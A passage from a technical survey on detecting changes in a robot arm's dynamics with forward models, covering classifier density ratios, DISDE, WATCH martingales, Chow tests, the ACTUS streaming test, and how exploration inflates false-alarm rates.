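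A single outcome can have a ratio of one even after a real change, so the engineer should average the log ratio over many new transitions. With perfect classifiers and unlimited data, this average is never negative, and it is zero only if the dynamics are unchanged at the pairs the arm visits. (Bayes-factor surprise is also a ratio of probabilities, but it compares a prior with the current belief and needs no sample from the new dynamics.)

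In *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Asawa and colleagues (2020) used the log ratio to correct rewards, so that a policy trained in one environment would suit another with different dynamics. In *DARA*, Liu, Zhang and Wang (2022) applied the ratio to a large fixed dataset from a source environment and a small one from the target, and penalised source transitions that would be unlikely in the target. In one experiment, the target was a simulated four-legged robot with one leg joint restricted to half its usual range. The penalties fell on the parts of a source recording where the leg moved in ways the restricted joint could not, so the classifiers had located the change within the recording.

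The effect on the final policies varied. For a simulated one-legged hopper, training on a tenth of the usual target data gave a score of 59.7. Adding ten times as much data from a hopper with a different body mass lowered the score to 53.6, and correcting the rewards raised it to 99.7, about the same as with the full target data. On another dataset, with the same learning algorithm, the correction raised the score only from 1.4 to 3.7, compared with 48.6 for the full data. These scores measure how well the robot hops, so they are only indirect evidence of the log ratio's accuracy.

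### Where the classifiers fail

The identity holds only where the old and new data overlap. If the arm never reached for the far bin in training, p_old(s,a) is zero there. Both classifiers should then output exactly one, and the difference of their logits is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Real classifiers give finite logits, but small errors in outputs close to one have a large effect. Outputs of 0.999 and 0.99 correspond to odds of 999 and 99, so the outcome appears about ten times as likely under the new dynamics as under the old. Outputs of 0.52 and 0.51 differ by about as much but give a ratio of only 1.04. The method is therefore least reliable in sparse regions, where the operator most needs an answer.

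With limited data, two batches from the same healthy arm will differ by chance even where they overlap, and a large enough network can memorise the differences. Liu and colleagues define a dynamics shift as any difference between the transition probabilities in a dataset and those of the environment. They point out that, under this definition, a finite dataset from a random environment always differs even from the environment that produced it. They avoid the problem by assuming deterministic dynamics, but a noisy arm doesn't satisfy that assumption.

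A study of bus control may show this. Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Completion-Aware Cross-Fidelity Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Line Bus Holding*, trained a controller that decides how long buses wait at stops so they don't bunch together. They had 3.28 million transitions from a detailed traffic simulator and generated more with one that needs less computation. To check how much the two simulators' dynamics differed, they trained one classifier on the state, action, next state and elapsed time, and another on only the state and action.

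The classifier with the outcome separated the simulators with an average AUROC of 0.95 on the training data, but only 0.45 on whole held-out episodes, slightly worse than guessing. The weights from the two classifiers were also very uneven, with an effective sample size of about 6%, so 1,000 weighted transitions carried roughly as much information as 62 equally weighted ones. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the classifiers had not learned a usable correction and gave every simulator transition the same weight when training the controller.

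The 3.28 million transitions came from only 30 independent combinations of traffic conditions and passenger demand, which probably made memorisation easy. An engineer who tested the classifiers on randomly chosen transitions might have missed the memorisation, because neighbouring steps of one episode would have appeared in both the training and test sets. A held-out score near chance doesn't show that the dynamics are the same. The two simulators work differently, and the classifiers may have been too weak to detect the difference.

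### Splitting a rise in prediction error

When a forward model's average error rises, an engineer can ask how much of the rise comes from new inputs and how much from changed outcomes for the same inputs. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a method called DISDE to estimate the two contributions. Their motivating example is a model that predicts employment from census data and is 70% accurate in West Virginia, where they trained it, but 61% accurate in Maryland. Accuracy may have fallen because Maryland's residents have different characteristics, or because people with the same characteristics have different chances of being employed there.

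For a forward model, the input x is the state-action pair, the outcome is the next state, and the loss is the squared prediction error. Let P be the old data and Q the new, and let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the expected errors at x under the old and new dynamics. These can be compared only at pairs that occur in both datasets, so Cai and colleagues introduce a shared distribution S, with density proportional to

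$$\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

where p and q are the old and new visitation densities. It is large where both are large and zero where either is zero. The rise in average error then splits into three terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{harder familiar inputs}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{changed outcomes}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{rare or unseen inputs}}$$

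The term for harder familiar inputs grows if the sorting arm now spends more time on grasps, which were always hard to predict. The term for changed outcomes grows if a familiar command in a familiar posture moves the elbow differently than before. Reaches for the far bin add to the term for rare or unseen inputs.

Suppose 80% of the old transitions were free movements, with an expected squared error of 0.01, and 20% were grasps, with an error of 0.26. The new data contain 40% free movements, 40% grasps and 20% reaches for the far bin, which also have an error of 0.26. The average error rises from 0.06 to 0.16. The shared distribution is two-thirds free movements and one-third grasps, which gives the first row of the table.

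| Case | Harder familiar inputs | Changed outcomes | Rare or unseen inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy arm, more grasps, new far bin | 0.033 | 0 | 0.067 |
| Same routine as before, elbow off by 0.5 everywhere | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| As in the first case, but the elbow fails at the far bin only | 0.033 | 0 | 0.067 |

In the third case, the forward model would have predicted a healthy elbow correctly at the far bin, so the fault causes all of the error there. The result is still the same as in the first case. The operator can therefore use a large term for rare or unseen inputs to locate the error, but not to determine whether the motor is healthy.

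The term for changed outcomes is better evidence, but it measures a change in the model's error, not in the dynamics, so a shift that partly cancels that error can make it negative. This is rarely a problem at well-covered pairs without hard contacts, where the model error is usually small. The engineer should also compute the old errors on transitions held back from training, because errors on the training transitions will be too small and will make even a healthy arm seem to have changed.

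Cai and colleagues estimate the shared distribution by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones, like the classifier on (s, a) above. Each old transition gets a weight proportional to the classifier's probability that its input is new, and each new transition gets a weight proportional to the probability that its input is old. A far-bin reach with a 99% chance of being new gets a weight of 0.01, so it hardly affects the comparison of outcomes. The weights can't exceed one, whereas the logits from the two-classifier method grow without limit in the same situation.

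Cai and colleagues found that in practice the exact choice of shared distribution had little effect on their conclusions. They also caution against reading much into how the error divides between the two input terms. Either input term is a reason for the operator to leave the motor alone for now, but only the term for rare or unseen inputs is a reason to record more data.

### Monitoring continuously with WATCH

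DISDE compares two finished batches. If an operator instead checks for a change after every new transition, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate will almost certainly raise a false alarm if she repeats it often enough. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) proposes a monitor that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm and tolerates mild changes in the inputs.

WATCH gives each calibration example, whose outcome is known, a score such as the size of the prediction error. It then gives each new example a conformal p-value, which is roughly the share of calibration scores at least as large as the new score. If nothing has changed, p-values are spread evenly between zero and one. Too many small values mean that errors have grown.

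The evidence accumulates as the wealth of an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit and bets that the p-values are not evenly spread. When she bets on small values, each new p-value multiplies her wealth by 1.5 − p. A p-value of 0.02 raises it by 48%, and one of 0.9 lowers it by 40%. If nothing has changed, she can't expect to gain, so her wealth is a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its current value. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the probability that her wealth M ever reaches a threshold c:

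$$\mathbb{P}(M_t \ge c \text{ at any time } t)\le \frac1c$$

With a threshold of 100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, even if the monitor runs forever. The threshold also delays the alarm. One observation can multiply the gambler's wealth by at most 1.5, so WATCH needs at least 12 observations to reach 100, however large the errors are.

An ordinary conformal martingale would also raise an alarm if the arm made more grasps, because the model's errors on grasps are large. WATCH avoids this by weighting each calibration example by the ratio of the new input density to the old, which it estimates with another classifier. Suppose the calibration set has 80 free movements and 20 grasps, and every grasp has a larger score than any free movement. A new grasp of average difficulty gets a p-value of about 0.10. If grasps now make up half of the arm's work, weighting raises the calibration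 grasps' share of the total weight from 20% to 50%, and the same grasp gets a p-value of about 0.25. Over many movements, the p-values are evenly spread again and the martingale stops growing.

A second martingale uses only the inputs and is based on how far each is from its nearest neighbours. When it passes a threshold, WATCH starts reweighting. WATCH also uses it to label alarms from the main martingale. If only the main martingale has raised an alarm, WATCH labels it a change in outcomes for the same inputs. If both have, WATCH labels it a shift in the inputs too large for reweighting to help.

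Prinster and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis from age. A somewhat younger population would be harmless because the training data include many young adults. A much older population would trigger both martingales. A new microbe that is especially dangerous to children would change the outcomes without changing the ages, so it would trigger only the main martingale.

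The experiments with WATCH used ordinary prediction tasks, with no agent acting on its own predictions. When the inputs in medical spending data shifted harmlessly, the standard martingale raised unnecessary alarms, while WATCH adapted and stayed below its threshold. On images, WATCH tolerated mild and moderate increases in brightness but raised an alarm at the highest level, with 70% of the images corrupted.

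When the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, WATCH took an average of 116, 190 and 173 observations to raise an alarm on three datasets. A method that tracks the model's losses directly, set to the same 1% false-alarm limit, took 537, 603 and 803. WATCH was about as fast as the standard martingale, so the reweighting barely slowed detection. On the medical data, it also labeled each of three kinds of shift correctly, based on curves averaged over 200 random runs. These averages don't show how often a single run would be mislabeled, which an operator with one robot arm would want to know.

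### When the agent's own actions choose its inputs

The 1/c limit depends on assumptions that a robot's data violates. For its main application, WATCH assumes that examples are independent, with one fixed input distribution before the shift and another after it. On the arm, each transition starts in the state where the previous one ended, so neighbouring transitions are strongly dependent.

Suppose a healthy arm holds an awkward grasp for 14 steps and each step gives a p-value of 0.1. If the gambler bets on small values throughout, her wealth grows by 40% per step and ends at 111 times its starting value. In independent data, larger p-values would occur among the small ones, and her wealth would usually fall back before reaching the threshold.

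The theory behind WATCH also covers some kinds of dependence, but not the arm's. It requires "bag sufficiency", meaning that a new observation may depend on which values came before but not on their order. The arm's next posture depends largely on its current one, which can't be identified from an unordered list of past postures. Prinster and colleagues added the bag sufficiency condition in a correction, after finding an example in which each p-value was uniformly distributed but the third still depended on the second. Their experimental results don't rely on the broader claim, and they name monitoring AI agents as future work.

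An engineer could partly restore independence by giving each episode a single score, such as its average error. If the policy is fixed and every episode starts from a freshly drawn position, the episodes are independent even though their steps are not. But the shortest delay is then 12 episodes instead of 12 steps, and the weights have to describe how the distribution of entire episodes has changed, which is much harder to estimate. If the policy is still learning, there is no fixed new distribution to estimate.

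WATCH's labels are also less reliable on a robot. A failing motor usually sends the arm into unfamiliar postures, so both martingales may raise alarms, and WATCH would then attribute the motor failure to a change in the inputs. The order of events might help. If the main martingale starts climbing while the arm is still in familiar postures, the operator has reason to suspect the motor despite the later label.

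The label for extreme inputs also doesn't mean that the motor is healthy. At a pair that the old data never covered, the correct density ratio is infinite, and the new transition outweighs the whole calibration set. WATCH would then rank the new score only against itself, and its p-value would be a random number that contains no evidence. In practice the estimated ratio is finite and usually too small, so a large error can still set off the alarm. Such an alarm means that the reweighting has failed, which could happen whether the elbow is healthy or broken.

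These difficulties arise because WATCH compares errors from different state-action pairs, so it must account for how often each pair occurs. A test that compares each outcome with the correct distribution for its own pair avoids this problem, because the outcome depends on the state and action, however the policy chose the action. An agent's control over its inputs helps such a test, because the agent can choose pairs for which the comparison is most informative.

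### Returning to well-covered pairs

After an alarm at the far bin, the arm can go back to a near bin and repeat a movement it made hundreds of times in training. If the elbow falls short there too, thin coverage can't be the explanation. If it turns as far as it used to, the motor is more likely healthy, although it could still have a fault that appears only at full stretch.

Suppose the operator initially considers a motor failure and a gap in the training data equally likely. If nine in ten motor failures would also make the arm fail the near-bin test, and a healthy arm fails it 5% of the time, a failed test raises the probability of a motor failure to 95%. A passed test lowers it to about 10%. If only half of motor failures would cause a failed test, a passed test lowers the probability only to 34%.

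The test movement should therefore resemble the original one as closely as the training data allow. It should use the same joint, preferably under a similar load, because a worn motor may still move an empty gripper normally.

Repeating the movement makes smaller changes detectable. At pair A, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the arm made 400 training visits, one test catches a shift of 0.5 almost every time. Catching a shift of 0.1 in 80% of cases, with a 5% false-alarm rate, takes about eight repetitions, and a shift of 0.02 takes about 380. No number of repetitions is enough to catch shifts below 0.014 at those rates, because the average of the 400 training visits is itself uncertain by about 0.005.

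DISDE makes the same comparison on its shared distribution, but here the arm creates the shared inputs by returning to the old posture. However, a fault may prevent the arm from reaching that posture, and moving an arm with a suspect motor can be dangerous.

### One model or two

The engineer can also use the new transitions to test whether a single forward model could fit both batches, by training one model on the old and new data together and a separate model on each. If the dynamics are unchanged, the pooled model should do about as well as the separate ones. If the dynamics have changed at state-action pairs that appear in both batches, the pooled model's prediction for those pairs has to fall between two different outcomes.

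At a single pair with n_old old visits and n_new new ones, using one average instead of two adds an expected squared error of

$$\frac{n_{\text{old}}\,n_{\text{new}}}{n_{\text{old}}+n_{\text{new}}}\,d^2$$

in total, where d is the shift, apart from a small contribution from noise. At pair A, with 400 old visits, 100 new ones and a shift of 0.5, this comes to 20. The noise accounts for only about 5, so the pooled model's total squared error is about 25 and that of the separate models about 5. If a pair has no old visits, the formula gives zero whatever the shift, because the pooled average is then just the average of the new data.

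For linear models, the Chow test from econometrics turns this comparison into a formal test. If R stands for the sum of squared errors of each fit and k for the number of parameters in one model, its statistic is

$$F=\frac{(R_{\text{pooled}}-R_{\text{old}}-R_{\text{new}})/k}{(R_{\text{old}}+R_{\text{new}})/(n_{\text{old}}+n_{\text{new}}-2k)}$$

The separate models always fit their own data at least as well as the pooled one because they have twice as many parameters, and the statistic accounts for that advantage.

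The test can report a false change when the batches cover different regions and the model has the wrong form. Suppose the true average outcome is x², the old inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the new ones between 2 and 3. The best straight line has a slope of 1 for the old data and 5 for the new. No single line fits both, so the test reports a change although the dynamics are the same. With a quadratic model, the difference disappears. A very flexible network can instead hide a real change. If the new inputs all lie slightly to one side of the old ones, the network can fit a sudden jump between the two groups as if it were part of the same dynamics.

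With neural networks, the engineer should compare the models on held-out transitions, since a large network can fit its own training data almost perfectly. She also needs enough new data to train the separate model. Even for a simple average at pair A, after a shift of 0.05, the separate estimate takes about four visits to predict new outcomes better than the pooled one. A network with thousands of parameters would need far more, and until then the pooled model may predict better even if the dynamics have changed.

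Retraining the forward model on the new data can't replace this comparison, because the alarm can stop whichever cause raised it. If the elbow has failed, the retrained model will learn how the failed elbow moves, and its error will shrink just as it would for a healthy elbow in an unfamiliar posture. The two cases differ in whether learning the new transitions makes the model worse at predicting the old ones nearby.

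### Repeated violations

A simpler way to use more transitions is to wait for several large errors before raising the alarm. Balloch's 2025 thesis, for example, requires two violations in a row. This works well against noise. With the threshold of 0.3 from the earlier examples, the error for a well-covered, unchanged pair exceeds the threshold on about 0.3% of steps. If the noise is independent from step to step, the chance of two such errors in a row is less than 1 in 100,000.

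Repeating an attempt does little against false alarms from thin coverage, because the model error at a given pair is the same every time. At pair B, where the dynamics are unchanged but the model is wrong by 0.5, the error exceeds the limit on about 98% of attempts. It does so twice in a row about 95% of the time, and ten times in a row about 79% of the time. Averaging many errors at the same pair removes the noise but leaves the model error and any change in the dynamics added together, so the operator gets a more precise estimate of their sum but still can't separate them.

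Waiting for violations at two consecutive steps is not much better than repeating the same pair, because the arm moves only a little in one step. If one posture is in a sparse region, the next probably is too. A more useful rule would count violations only at well-covered pairs and require them to come from clearly different movements. Noise or a local model error could still cause one violation, but a weak motor is a better explanation for several. Such a rule would take longer to raise an alarm and could miss faults that affect only one kind of movement.

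### A streaming test on a frozen world model

Violations from different movements are most informative if a single fault explains them all. Li, Yang and colleagues, whose robot arm had the hidden base-joint offset, test directly whether one does. Their method, ACTUS, uses a frozen world model, meaning a forward model with fixed parameters, to predict features of camera images. They assume that a fault transforms every command in the same way, for example by rotating it or scaling it down.

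For each possible fault, the model can predict what the camera should show if the robot carried out the transformed command instead of the original one. The test looks for this pattern in the prediction errors and gives less weight to errors in other directions. The pattern matters because the size of the error can mislead, even for a simple fault. A weakened motor moves the robot less, and smaller movements are easier to predict, so the total error can fall.

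In the simplest case, the only possible fault is a change δ in the strength of the elbow motor. Let J_t be how far the prediction at step t would move per unit of δ, let r_t be the prediction error with its sign, and let σ² be its usual variance. The streaming statistic is

$$G_n=\max_{k<n}\;\frac{\Big(\sum_{t=k+1}^{n}J_t r_t\Big)^2}{\kappa\,\sigma^2\sum_{t=k+1}^{n}J_t^2}$$

This generalised likelihood-ratio test compares the best-fitting value of δ with no change, for every possible starting time k. Large values mean that a fault explains the errors much better than chance. The factor κ, which is at least one, allows for errors in the healthy model that are correlated from step to step. The same test works for several possible faults, but the sums become vectors and matrices.

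Suppose the model predicts that the elbow will turn eight degrees at the far bin, but it turns five. If σ is 0.8 degrees and κ is one, the statistic is 14.1. At a near bin, the model then predicts four degrees and the elbow turns 2.5. Both results fit a motor at 62.5% of its normal strength, and the statistic rises to 17.6. If the elbow had turned the full four degrees at the near bin, the statistic over both movements would have fallen to 11.3. It would take eleven such movements to bring it below 3.84, the usual 5% limit for a single test. Normal movements at the near bin therefore count against a weak motor, but an alarm may already have gone off at the far bin.

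In simulation, Li, Yang and colleagues tested 254 faults on three tasks. With windows of 20 transitions, their theory predicted the test's AUROC to within 0.05. On the weakest faults, the size of the prediction error had an AUROC of only 0.44 to 0.60. For the streaming version, at a 5% false-alarm rate, the predicted and actual delays had a rank correlation of at least 0.95. When they repeated the experiment with a second world model, all 113 sets of runs with a fault raised an alarm, and none of the held-out healthy sets did.

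Those alarms came quickly partly because the test pooled evidence from 50 episodes with the same fault, so the first step already supplied 50 transitions. An operator monitoring a single robot arm would need to wait longer. On the real arm, the test used the wrist camera to estimate the base joint's offset at 10.1 degrees, when the true offset was ten degrees.

The statistical theory also holds when a planner chooses each action in response to earlier outcomes, because it depends on the errors given each state and action. But it assumes that the healthy model's errors average zero in the directions that a fault would produce. This assumption can fail where training data is sparse. If the model overestimates every movement of an outstretched elbow, and the arm works only at the far bin, the errors exactly match those a weak motor would produce. On one simulated task, Li, Yang and colleagues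 corrected the commands from the first step without waiting for an alarm. The healthy robot's success rate fell by 7.5 percentage points because the method was correcting a fault that didn't exist.

The test also covers only faults that in effect transform the commands. A slippery bench or a part that suddenly becomes heavier may not match any of these faults. Li, Yang and colleagues flag such cases by the error that remains after accounting for the possible faults. This error can again come from either changed dynamics or thin coverage.

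To calibrate the test, the engineer needs recordings of the machine made before any fault occurs. These show how strongly the model predicts the machine will respond to commands, how large the model's errors usually are for different actions, and how correlated those errors are from step to step. Like the calibration data for local thresholds, the recordings must include the movements the arm will make later.

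On a real robot, the engineer also needs healthy recordings from the same session, because small differences between sessions look like faults. Li, Yang and colleagues prove that without these recordings, the test cannot reliably detect a fault smaller than the usual variation between sessions, however many episodes it pools. Recording a short set of reference movements each morning removes this variation, but only if the arm is healthy when it makes them. If the motor failed overnight, the fault becomes part of the reference, and the operator can find it only by comparing the morning's movements with those from earlier days.

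## False alarms when the agent explores after deployment

Calibration recordings cover only the movements the arm made during recording. If the arm keeps learning after deployment, it will try movements they don't contain. The false-alarm rate can then rise steeply even though the motors, the forward model and the threshold haven't changed.

### An average over the pairs the agent visits

Let α(x) be the local false-alarm rate at a state-action pair x, meaning the probability that the prediction error there exceeds the threshold although the dynamics are unchanged. The false-alarm rate over a whole run is the average of these local rates, weighted by how often the agent visits each pair:

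$$\text{false-alarm rate}=\sum_x p(x)\,\alpha(x)$$

For continuous states, an integral replaces the sum. Once the engineer chooses a threshold for a given forward model, α(x) is fixed at every pair, but p(x) still depends on the policy. She can therefore rely on the false-alarm rate from calibration episodes only while the agent visits the same pairs in about the same proportions.

Suppose the local false-alarm rate is 0.01% per step at well-covered pairs and 5% in sparse regions. During calibration, the sorting arm spends 2% of its steps in sparse regions, so the overall rate is about 0.11% per step, and more than 90% of the false alarms come from those regions. When the arm later starts to explore and spends 20% of its steps in sparse regions, the overall rate rises to 1.0%.

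| Steps in sparse regions | False-alarm rate per step | Chance of a false alarm in 200 steps | Stops with a real fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | 2% | 1 in 3 |
| 2% | 0.11% | 20% | 1 in 21 |
| 20% | 1.0% | 87% | 1 in 87 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 99% | 1 in 99 |

For the last column, suppose that one 200-step episode in 100 contains a fault, that the detector always raises an alarm in such an episode, and that the arm stops at the first alarm. In 1,000 episodes, the arm stops for all ten faults. It also stops in about 195 healthy episodes if it has not started exploring, and in about 860 once it has. After exploration starts, an alarm raises the probability of a fault only from 1% to 1.15%.

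The third column assumes that steps are independent, but real exploration happens over many consecutive steps. If the arm explores throughout one episode in five, the chance of a false alarm in a randomly chosen episode is only about 22%, although the average is still two false alarms per episode. If it explores throughout one episode in 50, the chance is about 4%, so exploration still makes false stops more than five times as common.

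Some published guarantees on false-alarm rates rely on assumptions that exclude this problem. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) limits the false-alarm rate of a monitor that tracks an agent's rewards, but requires the agent's policy to stay fixed. WATCH tolerates shifted inputs, but only if the examples are independent.

*DARLING* (2026) instead runs a separate change detector for each state-action pair. Its bound on false alarms adds up a small probability for each detector, so it grows with the number of detectors but not with how often the agent visits each pair. With 1,000 detectors and a total limit of 5%, each may have a false-alarm probability of at most 0.005%. A detector that compares a pair's new outcomes with earlier ones also has nothing to compare on the first visit, which is when an exploring agent most often causes problems.

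### Thresholds from held-out episodes

When Haider and colleagues introduced PEDM, they tried three thresholds based on the five episodes they had held back from training: the mean score over those episodes, the maximum, and 1.5 times the maximum. They measured the results on severe disturbances with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of disturbed steps that raise an alarm).

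| Threshold | Cartpole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Maximum score | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 1.5 × maximum | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

About half of the test steps were disturbed, so a detector that raised an alarm at every step would have an F1 of 0.67. The mean scores below that on Cartpole, and both versions of the maximum score below it on HalfCheetah.

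Haider and colleagues attribute the HalfCheetah result to the amount of validation data. Its episodes last 1,000 steps, so five of them supply 5,000 scores, compared with 1,000 for Cartpole and 750 for Pusher and Reacher. A longer record contains more rare peaks, so its maximum tends to be higher. If all scores came independently from one distribution, a new healthy score would exceed the largest of n earlier ones with probability 1/(n+1), which is 0.13% for 750 scores and 0.02% for 5,000. The same rule therefore sets a much stricter standard for an alarm on HalfCheetah. With so few false alarms, the low F1 must come mainly from missed disturbances. If precision is close to one, an F1 of 0.60 means the detector caught about 43% of the disturbed steps.

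An alarm threshold set at the mean squared error on healthy steps raises many false alarms. For a single coordinate with normally distributed errors, the squared error exceeds that mean on about 32% of healthy steps. An F1 score computed on test data that are half disturbed does not show how serious this would be on a machine that is healthy almost all the time.

If the alarm threshold is the highest score from five healthy validation episodes, a new healthy episode still has a one-in-six chance of raising a false alarm, however long the episodes are. This assumes that healthy episodes are statistically alike. Lowering that chance to one in 100 would take 99 validation episodes, and the higher threshold would miss more faults.

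Haider and colleagues call their thresholds a first step with considerable shortcomings, especially when data are scarce. For an agent that explores, the source of the data matters as much as the amount. The validation episodes come from the same fixed policy as the training episodes, so even the one-in-six rate applies only while the arm follows that policy.

### Agents that seek out prediction error

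An arm that explores at random drifts into sparse regions now and then, but many exploration methods send it there on purpose. Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 that an agent should receive a reward equal to its forward model's prediction error,

$$r_t=\big\|\hat f(s_t,a_t)-s_{t+1}\big\|$$

because large errors show where the model still has something to learn. This is also the usual score of a forward-model detector. An agent trained on this reward learns to produce the highest scores it can, and so to set off the alarm.

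In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) tested this reward and several others on a 30-by-30 grid in which each cell showed the agent a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In one half of the grid, each cell's pattern never changed, so a model could learn it. In the other half, the pattern was random on every visit. The agent took 35,000 steps while its forward model learned, and Bhaskara and Wang then measured the model's error on the learnable half.

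| What the agent received a reward for | Final error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Visiting rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| Nothing (random walk) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error above the level expected after training | 1.86 |

The agent rewarded for raw error moved into the random half within a few thousand steps and stayed there. Its model learned almost nothing about the other half. Bhaskara and Wang's method, in the last row, trains a second network to estimate how large the error at each cell will be once the model has learned all it can, and subtracts this estimate from the reward. Random cells therefore soon become unrewarding. This agent spent 71% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, compared with 43% for the random walk.

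The rules of the grid never changed, so any alarm would have been false. For the agent that sought out raw error, the false alarms would have come from noise, which a detector could have accounted for by dividing the error by the noise variance. The improved method sends the agent to cells where the error comes from a lack of data, so better exploration can leave the operator with more of the alarms that are hardest to interpret.

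These alarms fade if the forward model keeps learning, as it did in this experiment. If the engineer has frozen the detector's model, the model's error on a cell stays the same even after a thousand visits, so an agent rewarded for that error has no incentive to leave the cell.

Rewards for novelty work differently but lead the agent to similar states. In *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?*, Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026) built an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules a player has to discover. A forward model predicts the next screen for each untried action, and the agent picks the action whose predicted screen differs most from those it has already seen in the level. With this model, the agent cleared the first level in 46% of runs, compared with 32% when it picked untried actions at random. An engineer who forbids such exploration to reduce false alarms would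 lose this benefit.

No published study seems to report how the false-alarm rate changes as a deployed agent explores more or less while the dynamics stay fixed. In the closest experiment, Zollicoffer and colleagues varied exploration during training. Their agent learned to cross a small grid world from left to right through a door, so it had little reason to look at the door from the far side. They then disabled the goal and counted only transitions involving the goal as novel.

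Their detector also flagged ordinary views of the door from the far side, and its accuracy was 0.49. When they trained the agent from both sides of the map, accuracy rose to 0.91 because the detector no longer flagged those views. The detector compares several of the model's own predictions and needs no hand-set threshold, so removing the threshold doesn't prevent these false alarms. The test environment contained a real change, so accuracy reflects missed changes as well as false alarms. The result supports the idea that thin coverage causes false alarms but doesn't show how quickly they increase as the agent explores.

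### Recalibrating on exploratory data

The simplest response is to let the healthy arm explore, record the forward model's prediction errors and raise the threshold until the false-alarm rate is acceptable again. If the same threshold applies to all state-action pairs, the detector then misses more faults in familiar postures.

Suppose the healthy arm's errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.1 at well-covered pairs and 0.2 in sparse regions. A threshold of 0.39 gives roughly the local false-alarm rates in the example above. If the arm spends 20% of its steps in sparse regions, the engineer has to raise the threshold to about 0.555 to bring the overall rate back to 0.11%. The chance of detecting a shift of 0.5 in one step at a well-covered pair then falls from 86% to 29%. Local thresholds avoid this loss, but only where the engineer has exploratory data from a healthy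 arm.

A threshold can also adjust itself during operation. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) monitored robots whose policies turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Their monitor predicts whether the robot will fail its task, and after each episode it learns whether the robot did. An alarm can be false only in a successful episode, so the threshold τ changes only after successes:

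$$\tau \leftarrow \tau+\eta\,\big(\mathbf 1[\text{alarm}]-\alpha\big)$$

With the paper's settings of η = 0.05 and α = 0.1, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. The threshold settles where about one success in ten sets off the alarm, which is the target rate α. After N successes, the false-alarm rate over those successes is guaranteed to be within 21/N of the target, or about two percentage points after 1,000. In simulation, the rate stayed near the target unless two kinds of drift occurred together.

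This guarantee doesn't depend on which states the robot visits, so it would still hold during exploration. But it requires knowing which alarms were false. The outcome of an episode shows whether a task-failure monitor's alarm was false, but it can't do the same for a detector of changed dynamics, because a good policy can finish the task with a weak elbow motor. If the engineer treated every success as proof of a healthy motor, the threshold would rise each time the detector correctly flagged a fault that the policy had compensated for. To use the rule properly, she would need a technician to check the motor after each episode.

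The guarantee also doesn't cover how many failures the monitor catches. Jadhav and colleagues point out that moving a threshold can't change the order of the scores. They replayed unannounced switches to a new task or policy version, using 434 recorded runs of real robot arms. After a switch, a monitor fitted beforehand ranked failed runs above successful ones with an AUROC of only 0.54. Refitting its last layer after each outcome raised this to 0.66. A detector of changed dynamics has the same limit, so the operator may need a better score instead of a new threshold.

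### Updating the model online

If the forward model trains on each new transition, the far bin stops being sparse after enough visits. Onoda and colleagues measured how many visits this can take. In 20 of the games, they identified 69 mechanics, or rules such as "this tile rotates whatever lands on it". Their model had trained only on other games and updated all its parameters after every transition. They counted a mechanic as learned once the model predicted at least 80% of the cells the mechanic changed and kept doing so until the recording ended.

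The model learned about four in five mechanics, and half of them within about 80 occurrences. Without updates, it learned only one in seven. Updating after every fifth transition instead of after each one lowered accuracy on the second to fifth occurrences by 10.5 percentage points. After 10 to 19 occurrences of simple key-press rules, the model correctly predicted about 80% of the changed cells in situations it had not seen, so an arm may not need to visit every posture near the far bin. However, the games are deterministic and move in discrete steps, and Onoda and colleagues did not test the method on noisy, continuous motion.

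However, a model that learns faster also learns to predict a fault's effects sooner, and the alarm then stops. If it needs 80 occurrences to learn how a broken elbow moves, the operator has at most about 80 occurrences to notice the fault.

How quickly an error disappears depends on how the model weighs old data. If the model stores a plain average for each pair, then after a shift of 0.5 at a pair with 400 old visits, the average is off by more than 0.3 until the arm has made 267 new visits. At a pair the arm has never visited, one new visit brings the error down to the level of the noise. An error that persists at a familiar pair is then good evidence of a real change. If the model instead moves 5% of the way towards each new outcome, both errors fall below 0.3 after ten visits, and the operator can't tell them apart by how long they last. Many neural networks that learn after deployment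 use a constant learning rate, so they behave more like the second model.

The engineer can protect against this by keeping a frozen copy of the original model. If the updated model and the frozen copy make different predictions about a movement that the training data covered well, the dynamics there have probably changed. But the updates themselves can also make the predictions differ. Once Onoda and colleagues' model had learned how an object moves, it predicted that the object would pass through walls. The first time something blocked a move, the model correctly predicted no change for only 58% of the cells that should have stayed the same, compared with 89% for the frozen version. A detector built on the updated model might therefore raise false alarms when a move is first blocked, where one built on the frozen model would not.

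An agent can absorb a fault even without a forward model. In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) designed an agent for environments that contain states it doesn't know exist. When the agent reaches one, it permanently adds the state to its list of known states and gives it the average value of the states it already knew. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the reward the agent loses while learning grows about as slowly as with the best existing methods.

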